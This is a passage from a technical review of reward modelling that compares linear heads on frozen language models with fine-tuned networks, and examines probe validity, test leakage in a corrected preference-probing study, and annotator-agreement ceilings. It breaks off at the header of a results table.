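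- With everything trainable, in small steps from v = 0, both v and a grow until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and a = 1.27. The training examples now come out right, but c is still 1, because an input of 0 gives no gradient to change it. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the network returns 0.79 where the right answer is 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test data vary in ways that the training data do not, fine-tuning has some out-of-distribution error at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't help. Their lower bound on that error grows with

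φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|

where v₀ is the head at the start of training and v* is the best head. In the example v₀ = 0 and v* = 1, so φ² = 1. Starting from v* would make it zero, which suggests a remedy: train the head alone first and unfreeze the network afterwards.

Their experiments used image classifiers. On test images like the training ones, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a linear probe 82.9%. On ten shifted test sets (for example, photographs after training on sketches), fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best averages on both kinds of test, 85.7% and 68.9%. The probe lost its advantage on the two shifted test sets that most closely resembled the training data, and also when the pretrained features were poor.

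On this theory, a frozen network outperforms a trained one out of distribution only if its features were good to begin with, so the reversal on HHH-Alignment would count in favour of selection. The evidence is weak, however, because HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so a difference of 3.7 points could easily be chance, and the two classifiers tied on MT-Bench. With 40,000 training pairs, the trained classifier was ahead on both tests, and with 400,000 it led on HHH-Alignment by seven points. With that much data, changing the network helped on unfamiliar replies as well as familiar ones.

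### Keeping a text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues chose a different remedy from training the head first. They kept the output layer that predicts words, attached the reward head to the same hidden states, and trained the network on both tasks at once:

L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

The text loss falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the preferred reply. The loss has a small weight α, 0.01 by default, but it still penalises changes that would ruin the hidden states for generating text. In tests, this simple loss worked more reliably than versions based on DPO.

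With 8,000 training pairs, the classifier trained with the combined loss scored 69.0% on Unified-Feedback, 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and 69.8% on MT-Bench, beating both the frozen and the ordinary trained classifier on every test. With 400,000 pairs, it scored 73.2%, 79.8% and 73.4%. The gains were largest on out-of-distribution tests and with less training data. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with a linear head, trained on 40,000 pairs, the combined loss raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3%.

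These results partly support both views. At 400,000 pairs, the regularised model is 9.4 points more accurate on Unified-Feedback than the frozen one, so changing the network is still worthwhile. But the changes help most when the network is also trained to keep predicting text, which suggests that a good reward model adds to its original features rather than replacing them. Increasing the weight on the text loss to α = 0.1 made out-of-distribution accuracy worse again.

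The text loss applies only to preferred replies, so it also trains the network on the same preference labels a second time. Some of the gains may come from this extra training rather than from protecting old features. When Wang and colleagues added this loss to their own reward models, accuracy rose by more than three points on all three test sets with the 8B Llama but fell on all three with the 3B one.

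### Training only the head or the network too

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more recent comparison in *Less is Enough*, a paper mainly about synthetic training data. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features missing from a dataset, and then generate examples that contain them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They also trained reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both ways, with only the head and with LoRA. The human data came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and the test was RewardBench, so every score measures out-of-distribution performance.

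With the full human dataset, the head alone averaged 64.7% and LoRA averaged 71.2%, a gap of 6.5 points, which is similar to the gaps Yang and colleagues found. The 71.2% comes from the paper's main results; its detailed LoRA breakdown repeats the head-only figures for this dataset, apparently by mistake.

With synthetic pairs the gap nearly closed. Li, Wu and colleagues tested seven methods of generating them in both settings, with the same budget of 300 pairs each. LoRA had the higher average for five methods and the lower for two, and the difference was never more than 2.5 points. The averages also conceal a consistent pattern. These are the results for the authors' own method:

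| RewardBench category | Head only (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 82.7 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Safety | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Reasoning | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Average | 74.8 | 76.2 |

For all seven methods, LoRA raised accuracy on Chat by 7 to 15 points and lowered it on Reasoning by 1 to 12. These numbers don't match the paper's summary that LoRA gives stronger improvements consistently across the categories. Feature distortion would explain them better, since Chat is the category most like helpfulness data, and Reasoning, which is mostly code and mathematics, is probably the least like it. Wang and colleagues improved reasoning by training the network, but they trained on Unified-Feedback, which is much broader than the helpfulness data.

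The head-only column also weakens the inference that a gap means features are missing. The same frozen network scored 64.7% with a head trained on the full human dataset and 74.8% with one trained on the best synthetic pairs. That ten-point gain is larger than the gain from LoRA on the human data. The hidden states could therefore support a score above 64.7%, but the head trained on human data had learned a direction that fit HH-RLHF's labels and transferred badly.

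Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found something similar in instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the network raised accuracy by 11 points to 61.3%. But when they trained on true captions paired with copies in which one detail was wrong, such as a red fence changed to blue, training only a head on the frozen network worked as well as full fine-tuning. The curated replies, by contrast, could differ in many ways at once, including style and length.

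This objection is weaker for the plateau on Unified-Feedback, where the training and test pairs came from the same collection. A head trained on 400,000 such pairs should be close to the best one for that test, regardless of what it might have learned from other pairs.

### Other explanations for the plateau

Poor training might explain why the frozen classifier stopped improving, but slow learning doesn't explain the plateau well. The classifier trained for ten times as many steps on the 400,000 pairs as on the 40,000, and its accuracy stayed the same. Yang and colleagues did train all their reward models for only two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that Li, Fan and colleagues used for their frozen heads. Poor training can limit a head's accuracy. The nonlinear head in *OR Else* ranked only about 60% of its own training pairs correctly after 3,000 steps, though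 a head of its size should be able to fit far more of them.

The head may have read the wrong layer. The final layer prepares the model's next word, and linear heads on frozen models often score higher when they read an earlier layer (5.8 points higher for Li, Fan and colleagues). Part of the 8.3-point gap may therefore come from information that gemma had computed and then partly discarded. However, *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes linear heads that read every layer of a frozen Qwen3 model at once, and a fine-tuned model still beat them on all four benchmarks. The task was to check whether text meets stated criteria, such as following an instruction or being harmless. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the heads, because each had 92,160 inputs in the 4B model and some had little more than 100 training examples.

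The missing information might also be present in a form that no linear classifier can use. The paper is inconsistent about the frozen classifier's head. The main text calls it nonlinear, while an appendix states that all the baseline reward models used linear heads. If it was nonlinear, then even a more flexible classifier reached only 64%, which makes hidden nonlinear structure in the last token's state a less likely explanation. Evidence from a related task also counts against this explanation. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), linear and nonlinear probes estimated Qwen3-4B's expected reward, mainly from its hidden states at layer 19. The linear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.83, and none of seven nonlinear probes did better than 0.81, though two had slightly smaller average errors.

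A head of either kind can use only the information in the last token's hidden state. If a reply contains a factual error in its second sentence, the hidden states of nearby tokens may encode the error, but little of that information may reach the last token, because it doesn't help to predict the next word. Training could then raise accuracy substantially just by changing which earlier tokens the last one draws on. The last token's state would gain a new feature without the network learning anything new about factual errors. Averaging hidden states over the whole reply is a partial check for this. Galatolo and Beloucif found that it made no difference to their probes, but averaging can also hide a signal that only a few tokens carry.

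The changes are sometimes small enough to suggest such rerouting. Yang and colleagues got their 72.1% with LoRA matrices of rank 32, which can alter each weight matrix along at most 32 directions. In Li, Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiments, which had only about 200 toxic training examples, LoRA beat updating all the weights. But small changes in many layers can add up to a new computation, so we can't tell what the network learned from the rank of the update alone.

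The large comparisons of frozen and trained networks all start from instruction-tuned models. This arguably strengthens the case that training must build new features, because instruction tuning gave these networks an extra chance to encode what people like in a reply, and a head on the frozen network still fell short. But the size of the gap may not carry over to purely pretrained models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that the finished reward model depends partly on which training stage its starting model comes from, and that some abilities from post-training seem to carry over into it. The closest evidence on a purely pretrained network is Galatolo and Beloucif's comparison of LoRA with a probe, where LoRA was ahead only on Nectar. But they used only 500 labels, a sixteenth of the smallest training set in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and the gap on Unified-Feedback took hundreds of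 thousands of pairs to reach its full size.

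## The view that probes read something other than preference

Linear scores on frozen networks rank about 60% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly and about 64% of Unified-Feedback pairs. The selection and building views differ on how much accuracy is gained by also training the network. A more sceptical view is that the scores may not reflect preference. The test answers may have leaked. Preferred replies may differ from rejected ones in some simple trait, such as length. Or the hidden states may record little more than the words of a reply, and the probe may itself have learned which words go with which label.

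If the sceptics are right that probes read something other than preference, the probes' accuracy should fall towards chance once researchers fix the flaws in their tests, and a simple rule should do about as well as a probe.

### What a control task measures

Researchers who probed language models for grammar faced the same doubt earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. A word kept its label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe can get them right in new sentences only by recognising each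 word and having memorised its label. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how much the probe can memorise. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, which is a reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe's 71.2% on random labels shows that it can memorise a lot too.

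The labels in a control task must be random but consistent, so that a probe can apply what it memorised to new text. Many researchers just shuffle the labels instead, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks in this looser way, as random labels assigned to inputs. But nothing a probe memorises from shuffled labels applies to held-out pairs, so a probe of any size scores about 50% on them and the check doesn't measure the probe's capacity. A true control task for preference could assign a random number to each word that might open a reply, then label the reply with the higher-numbered opening word as preferred.

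Galatolo and Beloucif used shuffled labels to check their plots of preferred and rejected replies. The centres of the two groups were apart under the real labels but coincided when the labels were shuffled. Galatolo and Beloucif take this as confirmation that the separation reflects genuine preference structure. The check does show that the plotting method did not create the separation. But shuffling removes every difference between the groups, so the centres would also have coincided if preferred replies had differed from rejected ones only in length.

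*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Hidden states hold each word's identity, which is half of what the control task requires. In the paper, a method that reads out parts of speech with prompts scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

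Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go further and call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. A network computes its hidden states from the text, so the hidden states can't contain more information about a label than the text does. They also contain no less if no two texts share the same hidden states. In this sense even an untrained network could encode human preference, since the replies contain whatever the annotators judged. The useful question is how easily a simple rule can extract the information. For reward models, "simple" should mean linear, because the reward head is linear.

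Pimentel and colleagues also suggest a better baseline than random labels. They compare the hidden states with a version that keeps each word's identity but discards its context. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states carried more usable information than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. The equivalent baseline for preference would be a linear classifier on word counts, trained on the same pairs as the probe. On the Yelp reviews, such a classifier slightly outperformed the frozen network of Radford and colleagues.

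### Three versions of one study

Faults in a test can matter far more than the choice of probe. In *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (April 2026) reported predicting 95.2% of the human choices in HH-RLHF's test set from the hidden states of a frozen network, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. This network passes its hidden states through the same block of layers up to four times and is not purely pretrained. An evaluator of about five million parameters read the states for both replies and returned one score, positive if the first reply was better. A linear probe on difference vectors scored 84.5%, while one that classified single replies scored 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin concluded that the network encodes preference mainly as a relation between two replies.

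Kirin then audited the work and published two corrected versions. The percentages fell as follows.

| Version | Evaluator | Linear probe on difference vectors | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 95.2 | 84.5 | |
| July | 63.9 | 56.5 | Scored both orders; kept each pair on one side of the split |
| November | 64.7 | 61.5 | Also kept the end of each conversation |

The evaluator's bias towards whichever reply came first had counted as accuracy, because the test always put the preferred reply first. To separate the two, one scores each pair in both orders and splits the score into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order:

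content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

An early evaluator returned about +13 for every pair and so reached 100% accuracy. On one pair it gave 13.16 in one order and 13.05 in the other, which makes the order part 13.1 and the content part 0.06. Kirin noticed this by swapping the replies, and changed the training to prevent it. The evaluator that produced the 95.2% figure had a milder version of the same fault. Its order part was on average 1.5 times as large as its content part, and in 75% of pairs it chose whichever reply came first. The April version mentions this offset and treats it as harmless. The corrected figures count a pair as right only if the content part has the correct sign.

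The linear probe had no such bias, since reversing a difference vector exactly reverses its score. Its problem was the split between training and test data. Kirin entered each pair twice, as h⁺ − h⁻ and as h⁻ − h⁺, and then divided these rows at random, so many test rows were exact mirror images of training rows. A linear probe that has memorised a row automatically gets its mirror image right, and memorising was easy because the probe had 2,048 weights and only 1,000 training examples. In the single-reply probe, which had a similar fault, 74% of test rows had their partner in the training set. If the same share of mirror images leaked here and the probe ranked the rest correctly at its true rate of 56.5%, it would score 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.565, or 89%. Leakage can therefore account for all of the 84.5%.

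In the single-reply probe, the same kind of leak lowered accuracy. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical except for the last reply, so their hidden states are similar, but their labels are opposite. A probe that had memorised one text as preferred would presumably mislabel the other as preferred too. Kirin had published the result as a pivotal finding, and writes in the correction that the error was hard to notice because a poor score seemed interesting, while a very good one would have raised suspicion. When both texts in each pair were kept on the same side of the train/test split, the single-reply probe scored 54.2%.

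Shuffling the labels before building the dataset would have exposed both the order bias and the mirror-image rows. Suppose a coin toss decides which reply in each pair counts as preferred. A biased evaluator still scores far above 50% if that reply always comes first, and so does a probe that has memorised mirror images, even though the labels are meaningless. Shuffling the labels of the finished rows would have broken the link between each row and its mirror image, and accuracy would have dropped to about 50%, wrongly suggesting that the dataset was sound.

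The last fault hid real information, because the software shortened long conversations to a maximum length by cutting the end, the only part where the two texts differ. Where it removed both replies entirely, the difference vector was zero and the probe could only guess. Keeping the end raised the linear probe's accuracy from 56.5% to 61.5%. The evaluator's accuracy rose only slightly, and that rise may have other causes because the July figure came from a sibling of the original model.

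By November the claim about relations had also been dropped, because the one-point lead that difference vectors still had in July was no longer statistically significant.

The final version also includes a small nonlinear network, which reached 64.9%, or 3.4 points more than the linear probe. With around 8,000 test pairs, that difference is larger than sampling error. Ouro's hidden states therefore contain some information about preference that a linear reward head could not use. The five-million-parameter evaluator extracted no more of it than the small network did.

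The study leaves a gap on what pretraining provides, because Kirin measured the purely pretrained version of Ouro only while the software was still cutting off the ends of conversations. The missing replies pulled the scores of both that version (55.5%) and the Thinking version (56.5%) towards 50%, and would have shrunk any difference between them.

### Whether 60% is close to the ceiling

Galatolo and Beloucif argue that their probes' 58–62% accuracy on HH-RLHF is close to the best possible, because annotators themselves agree only about 63% of the time. If so, the low accuracy would reflect noisy labels, and the sceptics would have little to explain. But a predictor can match one annotator more often than two annotators match each other.

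Suppose that each pair has a correct verdict and that every annotator independently gives it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

which gives p = (1 + √0.26) / 2, or about 0.755. A predictor that always gave the correct verdict would match the labels 75.5% of the time. Two fallible annotators disagree more often with each other than either does with the truth.

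The 75.5% ceiling assumes that every pair is equally hard. If instead 26% of pairs were obvious to everyone and annotators tossed a coin on the rest, they would still agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.37), but no predictor could match their labels more than 63% of the time. For annotators from the same pool, the ceiling lies between 63% and 75.5%. The 63% figure, however, is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the researchers were more reliable, the ceiling for matching crowdworkers would also be below 75.5%, and as low as 63% if the researchers never erred.

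Data from another project suggest that the assumption of equal difficulty is roughly right. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single labellers agreed with researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. The same arithmetic predicts a rise from 72% to 78% if all pairs are equally hard and everyone is equally reliable. Voting would not have helped if labellers had been guessing at random on the hard pairs. However, these were judgements of summaries, and conversations may be different.

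The 63% is also a rough figure from an unusually hard sample. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bases it on about 320 pairs, so the margin of error is about five points either way. Anthropic's reward model was several points less accurate on those pairs than on the full test set, but it still agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, so 63% is not a ceiling.

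Fully trained models confirm that accuracy above 63% is possible. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF using DPO with LoRA. DPO has no reward head, so a reply's score is how much training raised its probability. The model ranked 68.5–69.0% of the test pairs correctly. The two reward models that Cui and colleagues list scored 71% and 72% on the helpfulness part alone, and Kirin gives 72–75% as the usual range for reward models trained on the full dataset.

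Problems with HH-RLHF probably keep its ceiling below 75.5%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that it contains many more pairs of similar replies than other preference datasets, and annotators may well choose almost at random on such pairs. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence sooner than models trained on most other sets, which suggests its labels were already noisier. Song and colleagues also found errors in the test labels. On the pairs where another language model confirmed an error, trained models disagreed with the human label 73–83% of the time.

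Linear probes on frozen networks stop at around 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF, while trained networks reach 69% or more. Label noise, which explains why nobody reaches 90%, can't account for this gap because it still allows accuracy of 70% or more.

### An effect size that is too large

Galatolo and Beloucif also report how far apart the hidden states of preferred and rejected replies lie, using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Researchers conventionally call a d above 0.8 large. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, d ranged from 2.63 to 3.75, which the paper describes as a very substantial separation.

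Such values are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of their probes. If two groups follow bell curves of equal width along one direction, a threshold halfway between their averages classifies a share Φ(d/2) of single replies correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 93% for d = 3, and 91% and 97% for the lowest and highest reported values. Their probes ranked between 58% and 80% of pairs correctly and were 5 to 15 points less accurate on single replies, so they classified at most about 75% of single replies correctly. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a d of 1.35, and 55% to a d of 0.25.

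The paper says only that d refers to "the full-dimensional activation space" and gives no formula in the main text or appendix. One natural method is to divide each entry of the hidden state by its standard deviation, average each entry within each group, and take the distance between the two sets of averages. This would produce large values even if both groups came from the same distribution. With 500 replies in each group, the two averages for any one entry would differ by chance by about √(2/500), or 0.063. Over 2,000 entries, these differences would add up to a distance of about 0.063 × √2,000, or 2.8.

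It is a guess that Galatolo and Beloucif used this method, but it would explain why d hardly varies between datasets on which probe accuracy differs by 20 points. The results of their other test, a kernel two-sample test, are closer to what one would expect. This test measures how much two sets of vectors differ as a whole, with zero meaning no difference. The values ranged from 0.0012 for Llama on UltraFeedback, the only one of the nine comparisons that was not statistically significant, to 0.0789 for Gemma on Nectar. So preferred and rejected replies differ in these hidden states, but the two groups overlap heavily, as the probes' accuracy suggests.

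### Chatbot text in pretraining data

A model trained only to predict text may still have learned from preference training indirectly. People have posted many chatbot conversations online since late 2022, and developers also add machine-written text to pretraining data on purpose. Qwen 3's developers, for example, used earlier Qwen models, which had been through preference training, to write questions, answers and instructions for its pretraining. A network that learns to predict those models' replies learns what replies optimised to please people look like.

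A probe on such a network could find a real, linear preference signal without showing that human writing alone is enough to produce it. The problem is worst for UltraFeedback and Nectar, where GPT-4 produced the labels and chatbots generated many of the replies. A probe might score well on these datasets by separating typical chatbot prose from everything else.

The Llama 2 experiment that Galatolo and Beloucif ran to rule out memorised labels might also help show whether the result depends on chatbot text in the pretraining data. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining text, two months before ChatGPT's release. If the 78.3% on Nectar came from the pretrained version, very little of it can be due to modern chatbot text. If it came from the chat version, which was further trained on dialogue and human preferences, the question remains open. The 2017 sentiment unit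 doesn't have this problem because no such text existed then, though sentiment is an easier target than preference.

### Probes against simple rules

Length is the obvious surface trait to check, since annotators often favour longer answers, but it is of little use in HH-RLHF. Kirin found that rejected texts were slightly longer on average, at 169 tokens against 157. The first version also dismissed the norm (overall size) of the hidden states as a cue because it gave only 43% accuracy. That was a mistake, because reversing the rule would give 57%. When the final version tested such rules properly, ranking replies by length or norm gave between 51.8% and 52.9%, compared with 61.5% for the linear probe. The gap of almost nine points is about eight times the probe's margin of error.

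The sceptical view therefore fails in its simplest form. After Kirin removed the order bias and the leaks, the probe still scored well above chance and the simple rules. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is not purely pretrained, but Galatolo and Beloucif's probes of purely pretrained models scored 57.7–61.5% on the same dataset with at most 500 labels. They used a different sample of pairs, so the comparison is indirect, but length would have to be much more informative in their sample than in Kirin's to explain those scores.

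The higher scores on Nectar are weaker evidence that the probes read preference. Galatolo and Beloucif examined the probes' errors on that dataset and found that the preferred and rejected replies differed in length. They suggest training on length-matched pairs as future work. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length. They interpret these pairs as the most subjective, but a probe that relied partly on length would also do worst on them.

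A more careful kind of shuffling could settle this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for a different problem, where probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so that the shuffled labels were still related to position but to nothing else about the states. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

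To test whether a preference probe reads only length, one could put the two replies of each pair in random order, group the pairs by how much longer the first reply is, and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe that read only length would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels, so any advantage on the real ones would have to come from something else. The same method works for other countable traits, such as bullet points or apologies. It cannot control for every trait at once, so comparing the probe with a classifier trained on how often each word appears would be a harder test. More than a quarter of HH-RLHF's comparisons come from attempts to provoke harmful replies, and in those comparisons a few stock refusal phrases may predict a good share of the labels.

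## What a linear head can learn from a frozen network

If the network is frozen and only the reward head is trained, how good the head can be depends on the hidden states it takes as input and the comparisons it is trained on. The mathematics of a linear head on fixed features shows that the comparisons matter a great deal. On the selection view, they should matter much less, because the hidden states hold one good direction that almost any sensible set of comparisons should find.

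### Where the direction comes from

Write d for a pair's difference vector, h⁺ − h⁻. In a frozen network every d is fixed, so training only has to choose w. The Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on the length of w is

L(w) = average of log(1 + e^(−w·d)) + (λ/2)·|w|²

The first term is the same loss as before, because −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)). The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is usually called weight decay in training software.

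Each pair's term is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards along any straight line through the space of possible w. The average of these terms is also convex, and the penalty bends upwards in every direction, so the whole loss has exactly one minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point. A random initial head therefore does no lasting harm on a frozen network, though it can spoil good features when the network trains along with it.

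At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

λw = average of (1 − σ(w·d))·d

The factor 1 − σ(w·d) is the probability that the finished head still assigns to the wrong order. The reward direction is therefore a weighted average of the difference vectors, with the most weight on the pairs where this probability is highest. Because w appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation numerically. Li, Fan and colleagues prove a slightly more general version in their work on reward models for images and captions.

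Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum if some w ranks every training pair correctly, because making that w longer always lowers the loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using an earlier theorem about logistic regression, that the direction of w still converges to the max-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest w for which w·d is at least 1 on every pair. Only the hardest pairs determine it, regardless of how often each kind of pair occurs.

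### Two sets of comparisons on the same features

Suppose that hidden states have two entries, one for how accurate a reply is and one for how friendly it is. Annotators see only pairs that differ in one of the two. Either the preferred reply is more accurate, with d = (1, 0), or it is friendlier, with d = (0, 1). In dataset A, 80% of the pairs are about accuracy and 20% about friendliness. Dataset B has the opposite mix. With λ = 0.1, the equation for dataset A splits into two:

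0.1·w₁ = 0.8·(1 − σ(w₁))

0.1·w₂ = 0.2·(1 − σ(w₂))

For dataset A, the solution is about w = (1.48, 0.67). For dataset B it is (0.67, 1.48), a direction 41 degrees away. Dataset A has four times as many accuracy pairs as friendliness pairs, but the head's accuracy weight is only 2.2 times its friendliness weight. The head's predictions are less confident on the friendliness pairs, so each of those pairs has more influence on the weights.

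Both heads rank every pair in both datasets correctly, so neither dataset can be used to tell them apart. But they give opposite rankings for a pair outside both datasets, an accurate but curt reply and a friendly one with a mistake, where d = (1, −1). Head A scores the accurate reply 0.81 higher, while head B scores the friendly one higher by the same margin.

With no penalty, both datasets would lead to the same max-margin direction, (1, 1), because they contain the same two kinds of pair. Real preference labels are usually noisy, and in a large noisy dataset no direction ranks every pair correctly. The proportion of each kind of pair then affects the learned direction even without a penalty.

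### A reward model trained on altered captions

Li, Fan and colleagues applied this to frozen Qwen3-VL networks of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They made most of the rejected replies by altering captions that people had written for web images. Most alterations changed a colour, number, size or spatial word. Others replaced a caption's ending with that of another caption, or reordered its sentences and dropped some. A small share of the rejected replies were unaltered captions from other images. The head takes as input the hidden state at one layer, averaged over the reply's tokens, and has only 2,048 weights in the 2B model.

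The head was trained without preference labels, although they were used to choose the layer. Because the Qwen3-VL networks are instruction-tuned, the experiment can't show how much a head would learn from a network trained only to predict text.

Li, Fan and colleagues also work out what a reward model would learn from the comparisons. If the model could compute any function, and chosen and rejected replies were drawn independently, its best score for a reply would be, up to a scale and a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often that reply appears among the chosen replies for the image and how often it appears among the rejected ones.

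Suppose 90% of captions are correct, whatever their topic. If every rejected caption comes from another image, 90% of the rejected captions also correctly describe the images they came from. Correctness then cancels out of the ratio, and the score measures only whether the topic fits the image. If each rejected caption is instead a copy of the chosen one with its correctness switched, the chosen caption is correct in 90% of pairs, and the best score difference is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 in favour of the correct version.

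Their experiments are consistent with the argument. When they trained the whole 2B network using only captions from other images as negatives, it got 99% of those comparisons right but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of replies about images. Without this training, the same network scored 56.3% by choosing the reply it assigned the higher probability. Another head, trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions for the same images, scored 36.0%, well below chance. It had learned to distinguish human authors from models, which doesn't help on a benchmark where models wrote both replies.

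The table compares the best head, on the 32B network, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For one benchmark, it also gives the score of the same network when prompted to judge the replies.

| Benchmark | Linear head, 32B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Same network as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3 | 72.8 | |
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4 | 65.8 | |
| MMRB2 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 64.6 |

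Only the 6.6-point lead on VL-RewardBench is clearly larger than chance variation. That benchmark suits the head unusually well, since 749 of its 1,247 pairs test for hallucination, where a reply describes something that the image doesn't show. Training on altered captions is close to training directly for this test. The head ranked 81.0% of the hallucination pairs correctly, 66.3% of the reasoning pairs, and 47.5% of the general pairs, which is no better than guessing.

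### Which layer the head reads

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reads the last layer, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reads a single token at the end of the reply. Both choices work when training can move the relevant information there. Training a head on a frozen network can't move that information, so the head has to read the layers and tokens that already contain it.

In Qwen3-VL, the best layer for the linear head was four layers below the last in the 2B model, six in the 4B, and twelve in both the 8B and the 32B. In the 4B model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points, from 57.5% to 63.3%, on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that Li, Fan and colleagues consider most informative. They also used those categories to choose the layer, which inflates the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the same change added 2.1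 points overall and 7.4 on hallucination.

Averaging over the reply's tokens did 7.5 points better than reading the last token in the one full run that compared the two. In short trials on stored hidden states, the last token had misleadingly done better at three of the four sizes. Galatolo and Beloucif saw no difference between the two methods on text, so averaging may help only with long captions that have one wrong word somewhere in the middle.

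Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that in their assistant model, two replies with the same preference label had more similar hidden states on average than two with different labels, and that this gap widened with depth. This suggests that preference may be easier to read from the top layers but doesn't establish it, because a linear rule can separate individual replies better at a lower layer even when the average gap there is smaller.

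### Two heads with one score

Only the layer and the comparisons affected the result much. Changing the form of the loss, quadrupling the number of pairs, doubling the training time or reordering the pairs by difficulty moved the 2B head's benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Li, Fan and colleagues also tried 540 combinations of learning rate and other settings, and choosing the best one changed accuracy by 0.03 points. The theorem about a single minimum doesn't strictly cover these runs, because their optimiser, AdamW, applies its penalty differently. The results are still what we would expect if the features and the comparisons determine the direction.

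To test how the choice of training pairs affects a head, they sorted the altered captions with CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. They trained one 2B head on 15,000 pairs in which the alteration lowered CLIP's rating most, and another on 15,000 in which it lowered the rating least. The two heads scored almost the same on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%), while the first did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%).

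This real network behaves like the two-dimensional example. Two heads that read the same hidden states tie on one test and differ by 6.4 points on another because their training pairs differed. It is less clear exactly how the two sets of pairs differed. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of pairs the alteration came later than that, so the split depends partly on where the mistake was, not just on its type. Each head was also trained only once.

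For a third kind of comparison, Li, Fan and colleagues used automatic checks to sort captions and answers that Qwen3-VL had produced itself into right and wrong, then trained a 2B head on the resulting 3,462 pairs. When this head picked the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than for the model's default captions. Heads trained on altered captions had brought no such improvement. But the new head was worse at predicting preference labels, scoring 61.5% on VL-RewardBench against 67.9% for the altered-caption head it replaced.

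The direction a head learns also depends on the network's features, so its scores can depend strongly on a trait that its training pairs barely test. Two thirds of the altered captions are exactly as long as the originals, so the pairs provide little information about how the head should treat length. Yet the head on the 2B network favoured short replies, with a correlation of −0.57 between score and length, and the head on the 8B network favoured long ones, with a correlation of +0.44. On one benchmark category that depends heavily on length, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%.

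### What the frozen head missed

Li, Fan and colleagues also trained on RLAIF-V, a curated collection of preference pairs with labels from AI feedback. The table gives results for the 2B network, and each row used 15,000 training pairs. The VL-RewardBench column leaves out the questions that overlap with RLAIF-V's training data.

| Training pairs | Part trained | Held-out pairs of the same kind (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) |
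|---|---|---|---|---|
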